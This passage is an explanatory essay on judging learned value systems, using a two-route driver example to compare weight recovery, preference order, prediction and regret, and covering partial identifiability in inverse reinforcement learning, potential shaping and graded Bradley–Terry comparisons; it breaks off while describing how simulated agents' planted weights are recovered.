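# Judging whether a learned value system is correct: weight recovery, prediction and reward distance

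## What a learned value system is, and four things "correct" can mean

Value learning is the attempt to infer, from the choices a person or program makes, which values lie behind those choices and how much each value counts. A commuter who takes the slower and cleaner road every morning gives some evidence of how she weighs her time against her fuel, and a learning program turns many such choices into numbers. AI researchers want these numbers because software now makes choices for people, and a route planner or a negotiating agent ought to make the trade-offs its user would make. Programs learn from behaviour because, as *Value Inference in Sociotechnical Systems* (Liscio et al., 2023) argues, questionnaires often yield incomplete and hypothetical answers that do not match what people do. The values a program infers can be "right" in at least four senses, and a program can satisfy one while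 failing another.

### One driver, two routes

Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues (2026), in *Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, explain the idea with a car trip. A driver can take one of two routes to the same destination. Route 1 is short but runs through a congested city centre, so the car burns a lot of fuel. Route 2 follows a highway and is slightly slower but uses much less fuel. The driver values efficiency and sustainability, and each route has a score for both. The scores are negative, and closer to zero is better. Route 1 scores −1.8 on efficiency and −2.0 on sustainability, while Route 2 scores −2.1 and −1.2.

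The value grounding is the function that produces these scores. It takes an option and returns one number per named value, which fixes what the names mean in this setting. "Efficiency" means negative travel time. "Sustainability" means negative fuel consumption, estimated from the type of road without accounting for how the person drives. Someone who thought sustainability was about noise in residential streets would need a different grounding.

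Next come the value weights, which say how much each value counts for this driver. Suppose efficiency matters twice as much as sustainability. The weights are then 2 and 1, or 2/3 and 1/3 after scaling them to sum to 1, as researchers usually do. Multiplying and adding gives

route 1: 2 × (−1.8) + 1 × (−2.0) = −5.6

route 2: 2 × (−2.1) + 1 × (−1.2) = −5.4

so the driver takes the highway. This is a bit surprising at first sight, since efficiency is the driver's more important value and route 1 is the more efficient route. But the gap in efficiency is only 0.3, which counts double and comes to 0.6, and the gap in sustainability is 0.8. Weights are exchange rates between values. A driver with these weights will give up some of the more important value if the gain in the other one is large enough.

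The driver's value system is the resulting preference order, which ranks route 2 above route 1. Formally, it is a weak order, meaning that the driver can compare any two options, ties are allowed, and the comparisons never run in a circle. The weighted sum represents this order in numbers, but other sums can represent the same order, which causes most of the difficulty in judging correctness.

A real trip involves a decision at each junction. A trajectory is the whole sequence of situations and actions, such as one complete trip. A reward function assigns a number to each step, here each stretch of road, and the trip's score is the total along the trajectory. The highway's −5.4 would then be the sum of many small negative rewards. A policy is a rule for choosing an action in each situation. Chance events, such as a road closure, can make the same policy produce different trajectories on different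 days, so it makes sense to compare policies by their average total reward. Skalse, Motwani and colleagues (2023), in *STARC*, write this average as J(π) for a policy π, with later rewards counting somewhat less than earlier ones. The best policy is the one with the highest J.

Regret then measures the price of a mistake. Take a learned reward function, find the policy that is best under it, and score that policy with the driver's true reward function:

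regret = J(truly best policy) − J(policy that is best under the learned reward)

with J computed from the true reward both times. If a learner wrongly concluded that the driver cares four times as much about efficiency as about sustainability, the totals would be −9.2 for route 1 and −9.6 for route 2, and the learner would send the driver through the city centre. By the driver's own reckoning that trip is worth −5.6 instead of −5.4, a regret of 0.2.

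### Two kinds of evidence

Inverse reinforcement learning learns from demonstrations, which are records of what the agent did (here, a driver's complete trips). It looks for a reward function under which the observed behaviour would have been the best thing to do, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning starts from a reward function and looks for good behaviour. This only makes sense if the driver is reasonably good at getting what they want. *Value Inference in Sociotechnical Systems* repeats a well-known criticism that nobody can estimate a person's rationality and preferences at the same time from the same behaviour. A driver who takes the long way round may love the view or may be bad at reading maps. Demonstrations also carry little information about the options the driver passed over. If someone always picks *a* when *b* and *c* are also available, any reward function that ranks *a*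 highest fits the record, however it ranks *b* and *c*. For this reason, *Learning the Value Systems of Societies with Preference-based Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning* (Holgado-Sánchez, Vamplew and colleagues, 2026) calls it risky to learn values from demonstrations alone.

Pairwise comparisons fill some of that gap. The learner shows someone two trajectories, A and B, and asks which is better, and the pair can just as well consist of two mediocre trips. To get from answers to numbers, researchers mostly use a formula that R. A. Bradley and M. E. Terry published in 1952. If R(A) and R(B) are the total rewards of the two trajectories, the probability that the person prefers A is

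P(A over B) = exp R(A) / (exp R(A) + exp R(B))

Equal rewards give a probability of 50%, which moves towards 0 or 1 as the gap between the rewards widens. For the driver with weights 2 and 1, the gap between the routes is 0.2, and the formula gives a 55% chance of preferring the highway. The probabilities depend only on the gap, so adding the same amount to every trajectory's reward doesn't change them, but scaling the rewards does. With the weights scaled to 2/3 and 1/3, the gap shrinks to 0.067 and the probability drops to just under 52%, although the driver still ranks the routes in the same order. In the Bradley–Terry model, the scale of the rewards therefore determines how consistently the person chooses, which can't be inferred from the preference order alone.

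Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and their co-authors use the formula slightly differently, treating the number as a measurement, with no randomness, of how much better one trip is than the other. On efficiency alone, route 1 scores 0.3 higher than route 2, so an expert would report 0.57. On sustainability alone, route 1 scores 0.8 lower, so the expert would report 0.31.

### Grounding first, weights second

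Their learning procedure has two steps. The first learns the grounding, one value at a time. Experts compare pairs of trips on efficiency alone, then on sustainability alone, and rate the strength of each preference. A neural network assigns rewards to the stretches of road and is trained until the Bradley–Terry formula, applied to those rewards, reproduces the experts' ratings.

The two-route example shows why graded strengths are needed. Plain answers would establish only that route 1 is more efficient and route 2 more sustainable. They would also fit a grounding in which the efficiency gap is 0.8 and the sustainability gap 0.3. Under that grounding, a driver with weights 2 and 1 would go through the city centre, so the combined order would be wrong even though the order for each value was right. With graded answers, Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues prove that a learner that fits the data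 exactly recovers each trip's score up to a constant shared by all trips, as long as some chain of comparisons connects every trip in the data to every other. Such a constant never changes an order, whatever the weights. The proof covers only the trips in the data, though, and experts who can supply graded judgements are scarce, which the paper names as a drawback of the method. It suggests asking people to rate each trip on a simple scale as a stand-in.

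The second step takes the grounding as settled and learns one agent's weights, this time from demonstrations. The program guesses the weights and computes how an agent with those weights would drive. It counts how often this simulated agent would use each stretch of road, compares the counts with the real agent's, adjusts the weights to reduce the difference, and repeats. Neither step depends on the other's method, so one could get the grounding from a questionnaire and still learn the weights from behaviour.

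All of this rests on assumptions, and they differ a good deal in how believable they are.

One is that everybody shares the grounding, at least roughly. Otherwise two sets of weights can't be compared, because they are weights on different things. The authors point out that "fairness" can mean balanced give and take to one group and an equal split of the workload to another, and they limit their claim to areas, such as medical ethics, where a community has more or less agreed on meanings. In the paper on societies, Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues let individual groundings differ but still assume a near-consensus. There is evidence that differences in how people interpret values are real and not just noise. *Taking a SEAT* (2025) found that language models predicted a person's interpretation of value concepts better when given examples of how that person had annotated texts for sentiment, emotion,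 argument and topic.

Another assumption is that preferences come from a weighted sum with no negative weights. The sum allows trade-offs, but it cannot represent some ordinary preferences. For example, if three routes score (−1, −3), (−3, −1) and (−2.1, −2.1) on two values, someone who mainly wants to avoid doing badly on either value takes the third. No weighted sum picks that route, because with weights that add up to 1 it always totals −2.1, while at least one of the others totals −2 or better. A learner limited to weighted sums will still fit weights to this person, and they will be wrong however much data it has. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues acknowledge this limit and mention neural networks as a more flexible replacement, though these would not give weights that people can read.

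The assumption that seems to me weakest is left for last.

The shakiest assumption is probably that values drive the choices. In the model, habit, mood, money and everything else only break ties, but these things often influence people's choices more than that, and people are not always consistent. Liscio, writing about systems that consult citizens on policy, concentrates on cases where a participant's choice conflicts with the reasons they give for it, and proposes that an AI agent should go back and ask them. Weights may also shift with the setting. Holgado-Sánchez, Ossowski and Billhardt (2025), in *An Architecture for Learning Context-based Value Systems*, start from the finding in social science that human value systems depend on context. A driver might favour efficiency on the open road and sustainability in a crowded neighbourhood, and one fixed pair of weights would then average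 the two and fit neither setting.

### Same weights, same order, same predictions, same behaviour

Suppose the assumptions hold and the program has returned its answer. To show how the standards differ, this example adds a tunnel route that is not in the original. It is very fast but uses a great deal of fuel, with scores of −1.4 and −2.5 respectively. The driver's true weights are 2 and 1, but the learner has concluded that the driver cares equally about both values.

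| Route | Efficiency | Sustainability | Driver's total (2 to 1) | Learner's total (1 to 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, city centre | −1.8 | −2.0 | −5.6 | −3.8 |
| 2, highway | −2.1 | −1.2 | −5.4 | −3.3 |
| 3, tunnel | −1.4 | −2.5 | −5.3 | −3.9 |

The most natural standard is that the learner should return the agent's true weights. By that standard equal weights are wrong, because the learner returns one half where the true weight is two thirds. An experimenter who set a simulated agent's weights can check this directly. People will read the learned weights as a description of the agent, so errors in the weights make that description wrong.

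Yet go back to the original two routes and the mistake vanishes from view. The driver prefers the highway to the city centre, and so does the learner's model. The standard met here is the same preference order over all the options, and it is the one Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues adopt. Write V for the total that the true weights and grounding give an option, and V′ for the total from the learned ones. The two are equivalent over a set of options E if, for every pair of options e and e′ in E,

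V(e) ≤ V(e′) exactly when V′(e) ≤ V′(e′)

The size of the totals plays no part, and neither do the weights. The paper states outright that the learned function has to be equivalent to the one behind the observed behaviour and need not be identical to it. (Many sets of weights can fit the same choices, and in one of the paper's simulations the learned weights did come out different while the order stayed nearly the same.)

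Correct weights can also give the wrong order. Suppose the weights stay at exactly 2 and 1 but efficiency is recorded in units half the size, which doubles the efficiency scores. Route 1 now totals −9.2 and route 2 totals −9.6, so the order flips even though the weights are perfect. The paper warns that weights need careful reading because they depend on the units of the scores. Weights quoted without their grounding mean very little. Similar weights can also produce different orders, and quite different weights can produce the same one. A driver at 2.6 to 1 takes the highway and a driver at 2.7 to 1 takes the city centre, while drivers at 2 to 1 and 1 to 1 agree on these two routes.

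If the set of options will never grow, a learned value system only needs to rank them in the right order, and the weights can be ignored. We can learn only an order from choices, and a difference in weights that alters no choice is arguably not a difference in values. But when the tunnel opens, the true driver ranks it first and the learner's model ranks it last. Nothing about the driver has changed, yet a learned value system that counted as correct the day before now gets two of the three pairs wrong. Anyone who wants to use the learned values in a new city therefore has to consider the weights, or at least needs the learner to have seen options varied enough to tell the candidate weights apart.

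In practice nobody can check every pair, so the usual test is to hold back some of the data, train on the rest, and count how many of the held-back choices the model predicts correctly. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues define a closely related quantity, discordance, as the share of pairs in a given set that two orders rank differently. Both measures depend on which pairs are in the set. The equal-weights model scores 100% if the held-back choices are all between the city centre and the highway, but 33% if they cover all three pairs equally. The STARC paper by Skalse and colleagues makes this objection more generally, arguing that a test set can validate a reward function only on data like the test set, and that optimising the reward is bound to lead to situations unlike it.

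Under the last standard, a learned reward is correct if a program that optimises it behaves as the true reward would have it behave. The natural measure is regret, the true reward lost by following the learned one. With two routes on offer, the equal-weights learner has a regret of zero. When the tunnel is open, it still picks the highway, which is worth −5.4 to the driver against −5.3 for the tunnel, so its regret is 0.1. That is small for a model that ranks two of the three pairs backwards. Good behaviour is in one way an easier standard than having the same order, because only the top-ranked option matters. A model could misrank everything below the best route, and the errors would affect its choice only if that route closed.

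It can also be harder. Suppose the tunnel is open only half the time, and a driver who heads for it and finds it shut has to go through the city centre. Heading for the tunnel then gives either −5.3 or −5.6, an average of −5.45, so the driver does better taking the highway for a certain −5.4. A learned reward could give the tunnel −1, the highway −5 and the city centre −6. This puts the three routes in the right order, but heading for the tunnel now averages −3.5, which is better than the highway's −5, so a program that optimises this reward will head for the tunnel every day. When outcomes are uncertain, the sizes of the gaps between rewards matter, and an order over finished trips does not include them.

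Skalse and colleagues show that comparing two reward functions number by number can give a misleading picture of how similarly they rank policies. Multiplying a reward function by a thousand moves it a long way from the original without changing how it ranks policies. If a reward function has tiny values, flipping all the signs barely changes the numbers but reverses the ranking. Another approach is to optimise the learned reward and score the result, but this takes a lot of computation, and when the outcome is bad it is hard to tell whether the reward was wrong or the optimiser did a poor job.

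Which of the four standards to use depends on what the learned value system is for. In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2023) point out that recovering the exact reward function is often unnecessary, since every reward function that fits the data may lead to the same outcome in a given application. To compute a best policy, it is enough to learn a reward function with the same best policies as the true one. But that is not enough to tell a driver "you care twice as much about your time as about your fuel", which requires the correct weights in the correct units.

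Correctness is harder to judge for a real person, because there are no recorded true weights to compare with the learned ones. *Value Inference in Sociotechnical Systems* separates verification, checking that the process works as intended, from validation, checking that the people concerned are satisfied with the result. Its example is Amber, a citizen whose inferred values look very unlike everybody else's in a public consultation on COVID-19 rules. The list of values may have left out something she cares about, the program may have misread her behaviour, or she may not accept that she differs from the rest. Her software agent has to question her to find out which it is. How satisfied people need to be before anyone bases a policy on the results is still an open research problem, according to the paper.

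## What observed choices can and cannot determine

Take the driver who can choose only between the city centre and the highway, and who takes the highway every morning. A program knows how both routes score on efficiency and sustainability and has to work out the driver's weights. Write w for the weight on efficiency, which leaves 1 − w for sustainability. Compared with the city centre, the highway is 0.3 worse on efficiency and 0.8 better on sustainability, so the driver prefers it if

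0.8 × (1 − w) > 0.3 × w

which comes to w < 0.727. The choice shows this and nothing more. The driver may care only about sustainability (w = 0), or about both values equally, or more than twice as much about efficiency. This is partial identifiability, the condition in which the data fit a whole set of answers equally well. Collecting more data of the same sort doesn't help. After a thousand mornings on the highway, the program has the same inequality a thousand times over.

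### Narrowing the range

Different options do help determine w. Suppose two more roads lead to the same place, a ring road and a slow valley road that uses very little fuel. If the driver still takes the highway, each road they turn down limits the possible values of w.

| Road turned down | Efficiency | Sustainability | Limit on w |
|---|---|---|---|
| City centre | −1.8 | −2.0 | below 0.727 |
| Ring road | −1.9 | −1.65 | below 0.692 |
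| Valley road | −2.4 | −0.7 | above 0.625 |

The weight must lie between 0.625 and 0.692. This range includes the driver's true weight of two thirds but excludes equal weights, which fitted the original choice. The city centre no longer affects the range, because the ring road sets a tighter limit. A road worse than the highway on both values would not affect it either, because every driver would reject it regardless of their weights. Close trade-offs narrow the range, so one hard choice can narrow it more than ten easy ones.

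With a finite number of roads and no exact ties, the observed choices always leave a range of possible weights, which can be wide enough to affect predictions. Suppose the tunnel opens, with its scores of −1.4 and −2.5. Drivers with w above 0.65 switch to it, and drivers below 0.65 stay on the highway. Models with weights of 0.63 and 0.68 would make the same predictions for every recorded choice but different ones once the tunnel opens. The driver's choice would then narrow the range again, so an experimenter who controls the next option can choose it for that purpose.

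### Units and consistency

The weights and the range for w both depend on the units of the scores. Suppose someone measures fuel in half-litres instead of litres, which doubles every sustainability score. The highway now scores −2.4 and the city centre −4.0. For a driver who makes exactly the same choices, the weights change from 0.67 and 0.33 to 0.8 and 0.2, because each unit of sustainability counts for half as much. The totals are −2.16 for the highway and −2.24 for the city centre. Each is 1.2 times its old value, so every comparison between routes comes out the same. The range for w moves from 0.625–0.692 to 0.769–0.818, which is narrower even though the choices provide no new information.

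Even "this driver cares more about efficiency than about sustainability" can fail when the units change. Dividing the sustainability scores by four changes the same driver's weights to 1/3 on efficiency and 2/3 on sustainability. But if one driver puts more weight on efficiency than another when both are judged on the same scores, that stays true however the scores are rescaled. In their simulated road network, Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues set the units by dividing each score by that of the worst path for that value. This is a sensible convention, but the same driver could get different weights on a different map.

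People also don't choose with perfect consistency. The version of the Bradley–Terry formula that Skalse and colleagues analyse allows for this by multiplying every route's total by a consistency parameter β. At β = 0 the driver may as well toss a coin, and as β grows they take the better route almost every time. For the highway against the city centre, the logarithm of the odds is

−0.3 × (β × efficiency weight) + 0.8 × (β × sustainability weight)

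and here β and the weights only appear multiplied together. Weights of 2 and 1 with β = 1 give 0.2, which is a 55% chance of taking the highway. Weights of 2/3 and 1/3 with β = 3 give the same 55%, and so do weights of 20 and 10 with β = 0.1. No number of choices can separate these three drivers.

Researchers usually fix the value of β by requiring the weights to sum to 1. The ratio between the weights is the same with or without this convention. But suppose the products of β and the weights are 2 and 1 for one driver, and 4 and 2 for another. Under the convention, the two drivers have identical weights and the second chooses more consistently. The data fit equally well if the second driver cares twice as strongly about everything and is as erratic as the first. Any joint decision made by adding up several people's weighted totals therefore depends on the convention.

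Noise in the driver's choices also helps determine w. If the driver is perfectly consistent, the choices only narrow w to a range. If the driver is noisy, how often they choose each route also depends on the size of the gap in value between the routes. Suppose the driver prefers the highway to the city centre 55% of the time and to the ring road 51.25% of the time. The logarithms of the odds are 0.2 and 0.05, which gives two equations in two unknowns, with the single solution 2 and 1.

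If the second frequency had come out at 52% instead, the solution would be about 1.04 and 0.64, and w would drop to 0.62. With a thousand recorded choices, chance typically moves such a frequency by 1.6 percentage points. The estimate is this sensitive because the city centre and the ring road offer nearly the same trade-off against the highway, so the two equations give nearly the same information. Correlated values, such as fuel use and travel time on real roads, make the estimate even more sensitive.

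### Rewards for single steps

So far the program has known how each route scores on each value. Inverse reinforcement learning in its general form starts without that knowledge and looks for a reward for every single step, so many more rewards can fit the same behaviour. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) traces this problem back to Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell, who formally introduced the field in 2000. Ng and Russell acknowledged that many reward functions can explain the same behaviour, and they worked out which ones do when the agent behaves optimally and the reward depends only on the current state. The simplest example is a reward of zero for everything, which makes every policy optimal and therefore fits any behaviour. Inverse reinforcement learning is called ill-posed because behaviour alone does not determine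 a single reward.

Less silly alternatives exist too. In 1999 Ng, Harada and Russell described potential shaping, a change to a reward function that moves reward earlier or later. Choose any number Φ(s) for each state s, with zero for final states, and replace the reward R by

R′(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + γ × Φ(s′) − Φ(s)

Here s is the state the agent leaves, a is its action, s′ is the state it reaches, and γ is the discount factor, which makes later rewards count for less. The agent gains a bonus when it arrives at a state and loses it when it leaves. Over a whole trip the bonuses cancel, apart from the one at the start. Ng and his co-authors proved that this change never alters which policies are best, whatever the environment.

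A three-state example illustrates this. A driver goes from home to the office, either straight through the city centre or along the highway through a junction. In this example, γ = 1, the junction has a potential of 4, and the other two states have a potential of zero.

| Step | Original reward | Shaped reward |
|---|---|---|
| Home to office, city centre | −5.6 | −5.6 |
| Home to junction, highway | −3.0 | +1.0 |
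| Junction to office, highway | −2.4 | −6.4 |
| Highway trip in total | −5.4 | −5.4 |

The driver's route doesn't support the conclusion that they enjoy driving to the junction and hate the last stretch, even though the shaped column would imply this if read as a description of the driver. If home also had a potential of, say, 1, both trips would lose 1 and the gap between them would still be 0.2. Because shaping changes the rewards but not the gap between trips, researchers who measure the distance between two reward functions first rewrite both in a standard form, a step they call canonicalisation.

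Noisy drivers don't remove the problem. Their choices show how much better one action is than another in the same state, and *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (2025) explains that the probabilities depend on nothing else. If every action available at home becomes better by the same amount, the driver behaves as before. *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning* (2025) gives a formula for the entire set of rewards that fit a given noisy policy:

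reward of an action = log(probability of the action) + ν(current state) − γ × average of ν(next state)

where ν can be any numbers at all, as long as the final one is zero. For the driver with a 55% chance of taking the highway, setting every ν to zero gives −0.80 for the city centre, −0.60 for the first stretch of highway and 0 for the last. Setting ν to −4.80 at home and −2.4 at the junction gives back the original −5.6, −3.0 and −2.4. Both describe the same driver, and all they have in common is the gap of 0.2. The paper chooses among the candidates by preferring rewards that are sparse (mostly zero) or have a simple structure. That may well be a good guess about how rewards usually look, but the guess comes from the researcher and not from the driver.

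The weights model avoids most of this ambiguity because its learner can adjust only two weights. A bonus of 4 for reaching the junction isn't a weighted sum of travel time and fuel consumption, so the learner can't produce it. However, someone has to supply the right grounding first.

### What each kind of data leaves open

Skalse and colleagues worked out, for each common type of data, exactly which changes to a reward function even unlimited data could not reveal. In their framework, a data source is good enough for a purpose if any two reward functions that would produce the same data also give the same result for that purpose. The table gives their main results. The results for the noisy cases assume that the learner already knows β.

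| What the learner observes | What stays open |
|---|---|
| All the best actions in every state | Any change that keeps the same actions best |
| How often a noisy agent takes each action | Potential shaping, and moving reward between the possible outcomes of one action |
| Exact totals of complete trips | Potential shaping with zero potential at every starting point, and steps that no trip can reach |
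| Noisy comparisons of complete trips | Potential shaping with equal potential at every starting point, and steps that no trip can reach |
| Choices between lotteries over complete trips | The same, plus the overall scale |
| Noisy comparisons of any fragments of trips | Only steps that cannot happen |
| Error-free comparisons of any fragments | At least the scale, and in some environments much more |

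Optimal behaviour is among the least informative kinds of data about a reward function. If the driver always takes the highway, the city centre could be worth −5.41 or −1,000. Comparisons of fragments are the most informative. In the three-state example, suppose we ask a driver with β = 1 to compare driving from home to the junction with not driving at all. They would prefer the drive about 5% of the time under the original reward of −3.0 and about 73% of the time under the shaped reward of +1.0. Asking this question often enough would distinguish two reward functions that no amount of observed driving could. However, the theorem assumes that people have a view on such fragments and that their answers follow the formula, and hardly anybody has a view on how good two thirds of a commute is.

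The table also shows that noisy comparisons reveal more than error-free ones. People make more errors when two options are close, so the frequency of errors indicates the size of the gap. Skalse and colleagues warn that this relies heavily on the exact form of the noise. With many other kinds of noise, the frequencies would not indicate the size of the gaps. Choices involving lotteries also provide information about the gaps. Someone who takes the highway for certain rather than an even gamble on the tunnel has revealed something about how large the differences are.

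Almost every source in the table is good enough for computing a best policy in the same environment. The exception is error-free comparisons, which can give the wrong policy when outcomes are uncertain. Ranking all policies correctly, good and bad, is a stricter aim. The *STARC* paper by Skalse and colleagues quotes the result that two reward functions rank all policies alike if and only if one can be turned into the other by a combination of potential shaping, multiplying by a positive number, and moving reward between the possible outcomes of one action.

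Moving reward between outcomes is harmless until the environment changes. In the earlier example, the tunnel is open half the time, and the driver stays on the highway because heading for the tunnel averages −5.45 (−5.3 if it is open, −5.6 if it is shut). A learner might assign −6.45 to finding the tunnel open and −4.45 to finding it shut. The average is still −5.45, so the driver's choices cannot reveal the mistake. If the tunnel then starts to open nine days out of ten, heading for it is worth −5.33 to the real driver, who should now go. Under the learned reward it is worth −6.25, so the program keeps the driver on the highway.

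Skalse and colleagues prove more generally that if the learner can't rule out such changes, the learned average reward could be anything wherever the new environment behaves differently from the old one. This particular ambiguity disappears if the reward can depend only on the state and the action, not on where the action leads. Watching the same driver under both sets of opening hours also removes much of it, because two different averages determine two numbers. According to Skalse and Abate, Cao and colleagues found in 2021 that data from several environments reduce ambiguity in this way.

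Work from 2025 and 2026 mostly extends these limits. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) connects them with econometrics, where Magnac and Thesmar studied the same question in 2002 for models of people's choices over time. It states that behaviour determines a reward on states and actions only up to shaping, "regardless of how rich the data is". If the reward depends on the state alone, behaviour can determine it up to a constant, but only when actions lead to sufficiently different places. In a town where every turning leads to the same next junction, watching someone turn left shows nothing about which junctions they like. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proves the same limit beyond finite road maps, for very general environments that include continuous ones, where behaviour also leaves the reward undetermined on events that have zero probability.

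For language models, *IR³* (2026) recovers a reward function by comparing a trained model's outputs with those of a baseline model, and shows that this determines the reward only up to a constant that can differ for each prompt. A researcher can therefore compare the rewards of two answers to the same prompt, but not of answers to different prompts.

Recovering a reward is harder when two agents respond to each other. *Learning Rewards in Strategic Games* (2026) shows that exact recovery can be impossible from observing only one fixed pair of strategies. It aims instead for a reward that leads to approximately the same best responses as the true one. This is probably the right way to weaken the goal, since it keeps the part of the reward that shows up in how the agents play, but it gives up on describing what an agent wants.

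### Why graded comparisons get further

The weights model needs a correct grounding, so Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues learn the grounding from experts' graded comparisons. Three propositions cover what these grades can establish.

By Proposition 1, exact grades determine every trip's score up to one shared constant, provided a chain of comparisons links all the trips. If a grade y follows the Bradley–Terry formula exactly, log(y / (1 − y)) is the difference between the two trips' scores. Suppose an expert compares the city centre with the highway, and the ring road with the valley road, but never compares across the pairs. The learner could then add 10 to both scores in one pair and fit the answers just as well. A single comparison between the highway and the ring road would remove this ambiguity.

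The proof also assumes that the learner can represent the true reward function, and it does not cover single steps. The junction bonus would go undetected because it leaves the total for the highway trip at −5.4.

Proposition 2 allows the learned scores to differ from the true ones by a constant, which can vary between values, and a positive multiplier b, which must be the same for all values. Errors of this kind don't change any driver's preference order, whatever their weights. If b were 1 for efficiency and 2 for sustainability, the same weights would produce a different order, as in the earlier change of units. Exact grades guarantee b = 1 for every value, so Proposition 1 establishes the condition required by Proposition 2.

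Ratings on a simple scale, which the paper suggests as a substitute for exact grades, don't guarantee this. Suppose people reasonably rate the city centre 4 out of 5 and the highway 3 on efficiency, and 2 and 4 on sustainability. The gaps between the routes are then 1 and 2, while the true gaps are 0.3 and 0.8. A driver who gives efficiency a weight of 2 and sustainability a weight of 1 prefers the highway under the true gaps, but the ratings make the routes tie. If the raters had spread their efficiency scores a little more widely, the driver would seem to prefer the city centre.

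Proposition 3 also covers trips outside the data, but it relies on the strong assumption that the reward is a weighted sum of p known features of each stretch of road, such as travel time and fuel consumption. Under this assumption, comparisons among only p + 1 suitable trips recover the reward function exactly, including the reward for single steps. The trips are suitable if a table with one row per trip, containing the trip's feature totals followed by a 1, has full rank, meaning that no row is a linear combination of the others. With two features, this means that the three trips, drawn as points on a graph, must not lie on a straight line. The city centre, highway and ring road trips meet this condition, but they lie close to a line, and this near-repetition is also what made the earlier noisy estimate so fragile.

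The simulated road network has three features, so four trips would be enough in principle. The experiment used 7,000 comparisons because, as Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues acknowledge, in practice nobody knows in advance whether the reward is linear in the features or which trips to compare.

### Telling values from mistakes

All the calculations so far assume that the driver knows the roads and chooses sensibly, apart from some noise. Drop that and the limits on w go too. A driver with w = 0.9 should take the city centre. But if this driver wrongly believes that the city centre scores −2.3 on efficiency instead of −1.8, they will take the highway, and the program will conclude that w is below 0.727. Armstrong and Mindermann (2018), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, argue that this problem is deeper than the ambiguities above, because observing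 the person in more environments need not resolve it. Their argument has roughly these steps:

1. What a person does results from a reward function and a planner, meaning whatever turns wants into actions, mistakes included.
2. Any behaviour is compatible with any reward function, given a suitable planner.
3. Preferring simple explanations doesn't help, because some absurd combinations of planner and reward are about as simple as the simplest one.
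4. The combinations that people would find reasonable are more complicated than that.
5. So neither behaviour nor simplicity picks out the person's real values.

Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the learner already knows the person's entire policy and the environment, so further observation could teach it nothing. Even then, any reward function fits the person's behaviour if it is paired with a planner that ignores the reward and always produces that behaviour. This matters for anyone who wants to help the person. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a 2017 result by Everitt and colleagues that, whatever policy a helper follows, some reward function gives that policy at least half of the worst possible regret.

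The third step, which is the original part of the paper, addresses the obvious reply, Occam's razor. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest program that produces the planner and the reward function. They then construct three absurd combinations. In one, the person wants nothing and acts as they do regardless. In another, the person gets a reward of 1 for doing exactly what they do and greedily maximizes it, which makes them perfectly rational by definition. In the last, the person gets a reward of −1 for everything they do and greedily minimizes their reward.

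All three have short descriptions. Any program that describes a planner and a reward function can also compute the resulting behaviour, and a few more lines turn that behaviour into one of the absurd combinations. Reversing the signs takes even less. A driver who wants to get to work quickly and plans well behaves exactly like one who wants to arrive late and always chooses the worst plan for doing so, and describing the second driver takes about two extra minus signs.

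The fourth step is a conjecture, supported by arguments but not proved. A reasonable account of someone's mistakes has to contain a lot of detail. For example, one experiment found that the last digits of people's social security numbers influenced how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A reasonable planner would have to include this effect, with the right percentages for each good. People's judgements of what counts as a mistake also vary between cultures, and sometimes from one day to the next in the same person. Finding the reasonable combination therefore seems to require information that the behaviour alone does not contain.

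The argument depends on the conjecture more than it may appear to, because the paper establishes only that the absurd combinations are nearly as simple as the simplest one, within a constant set by the programming language. If the reasonable combination were the simplest, a strict simplicity rule would still choose it by a few bits. Each bit doubles the odds, so a margin of five bits would mean odds of 32 to 1. A different programming language could eliminate that margin, though, and the arguments about chocolate and culture make it doubtful that the reasonable combination is the simplest. I consider the third step solid and the fourth plausible.

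Another objection is that the same argument would undermine physics, which splits the world into laws and starting conditions. A program could compute the whole history of the universe from the true laws, then relabel that history as "starting conditions", leaving no laws. That program is only slightly longer than the sensible description, and nobody concludes that physics is hopeless. But if the parallel holds, simplicity alone isn't enough in physics either, and the conclusion about values stands. Simplicity may be enough to predict what a person does, but it doesn't settle which parts of the behavior come from wants and which from errors. People may also have no reward function in their heads, in which case there is no true split to find.

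People routinely judge each other's wishes and mistakes, and often agree, so they must share assumptions that go beyond simplicity. Armstrong and Mindermann call these normative assumptions and propose building a minimal set of them into the learner, rather than concluding that the task is impossible. Asking people what they want still requires an assumption, since an answer is one more piece of behaviour, but a milder one. For example, "people usually mean what they say about their commute" is much easier to accept than "people always take the best route".

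Most practical work adds such assumptions piecemeal. Skalse and Abate list models that build in known human tendencies, such as overvaluing the near future or disliking risk. They also describe a 2019 attempt by Shah and colleagues to learn the planner from data, in a separate step from the reward, which ran into significant practical difficulties. Chan and colleagues found in 2021 that a wrong model of human behaviour can cause large errors in the inferred reward, but that the errors shrink as the model improves. This suggests that a learner doesn't need a perfect theory of human error, though how accurate its model must be depends on the kind of mistake. Freedman and colleagues showed in 2020 that a wrong assumption about which options a person was choosing from can be catastrophic. In the road example, if the driver had never heard of the valley road, not taking it would be no evidence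 of their preferences, and the lower limit of 0.625 would drop to zero.

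## Recovering weights planted in simulated agents

Researchers can't look up a real commuter's true weights, so to check a learner's answer they simulate a commuter. They pick a set of weights, program an agent that chooses by them, and give the learner the agent's behaviour but not the weights. Then they compare the weights the learner infers with the ones they planted. They don't have to separate what the agent wants from its mistakes, because they wrote both its reward and the rule by which it acts. This is the most direct test of a value learner, but when the same people build the agent and the learner, the agent's behaviour tends to be easy for the learner to interpret.

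Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues ran the test in two simulated worlds. Recovery was almost perfect in one and patchy in the other, and much of the difference comes from how the learner adjusts its weights.

### How the weights move

The learner starts from arbitrary weights and adjusts them until its simulated agent takes each action as often as the real one. Multiplying the action counts by the grounding scores gives each agent's average total on each value, and every adjustment comes down to

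change in a value's weight = learning rate × (real agent's average total − simulated agent's average total)

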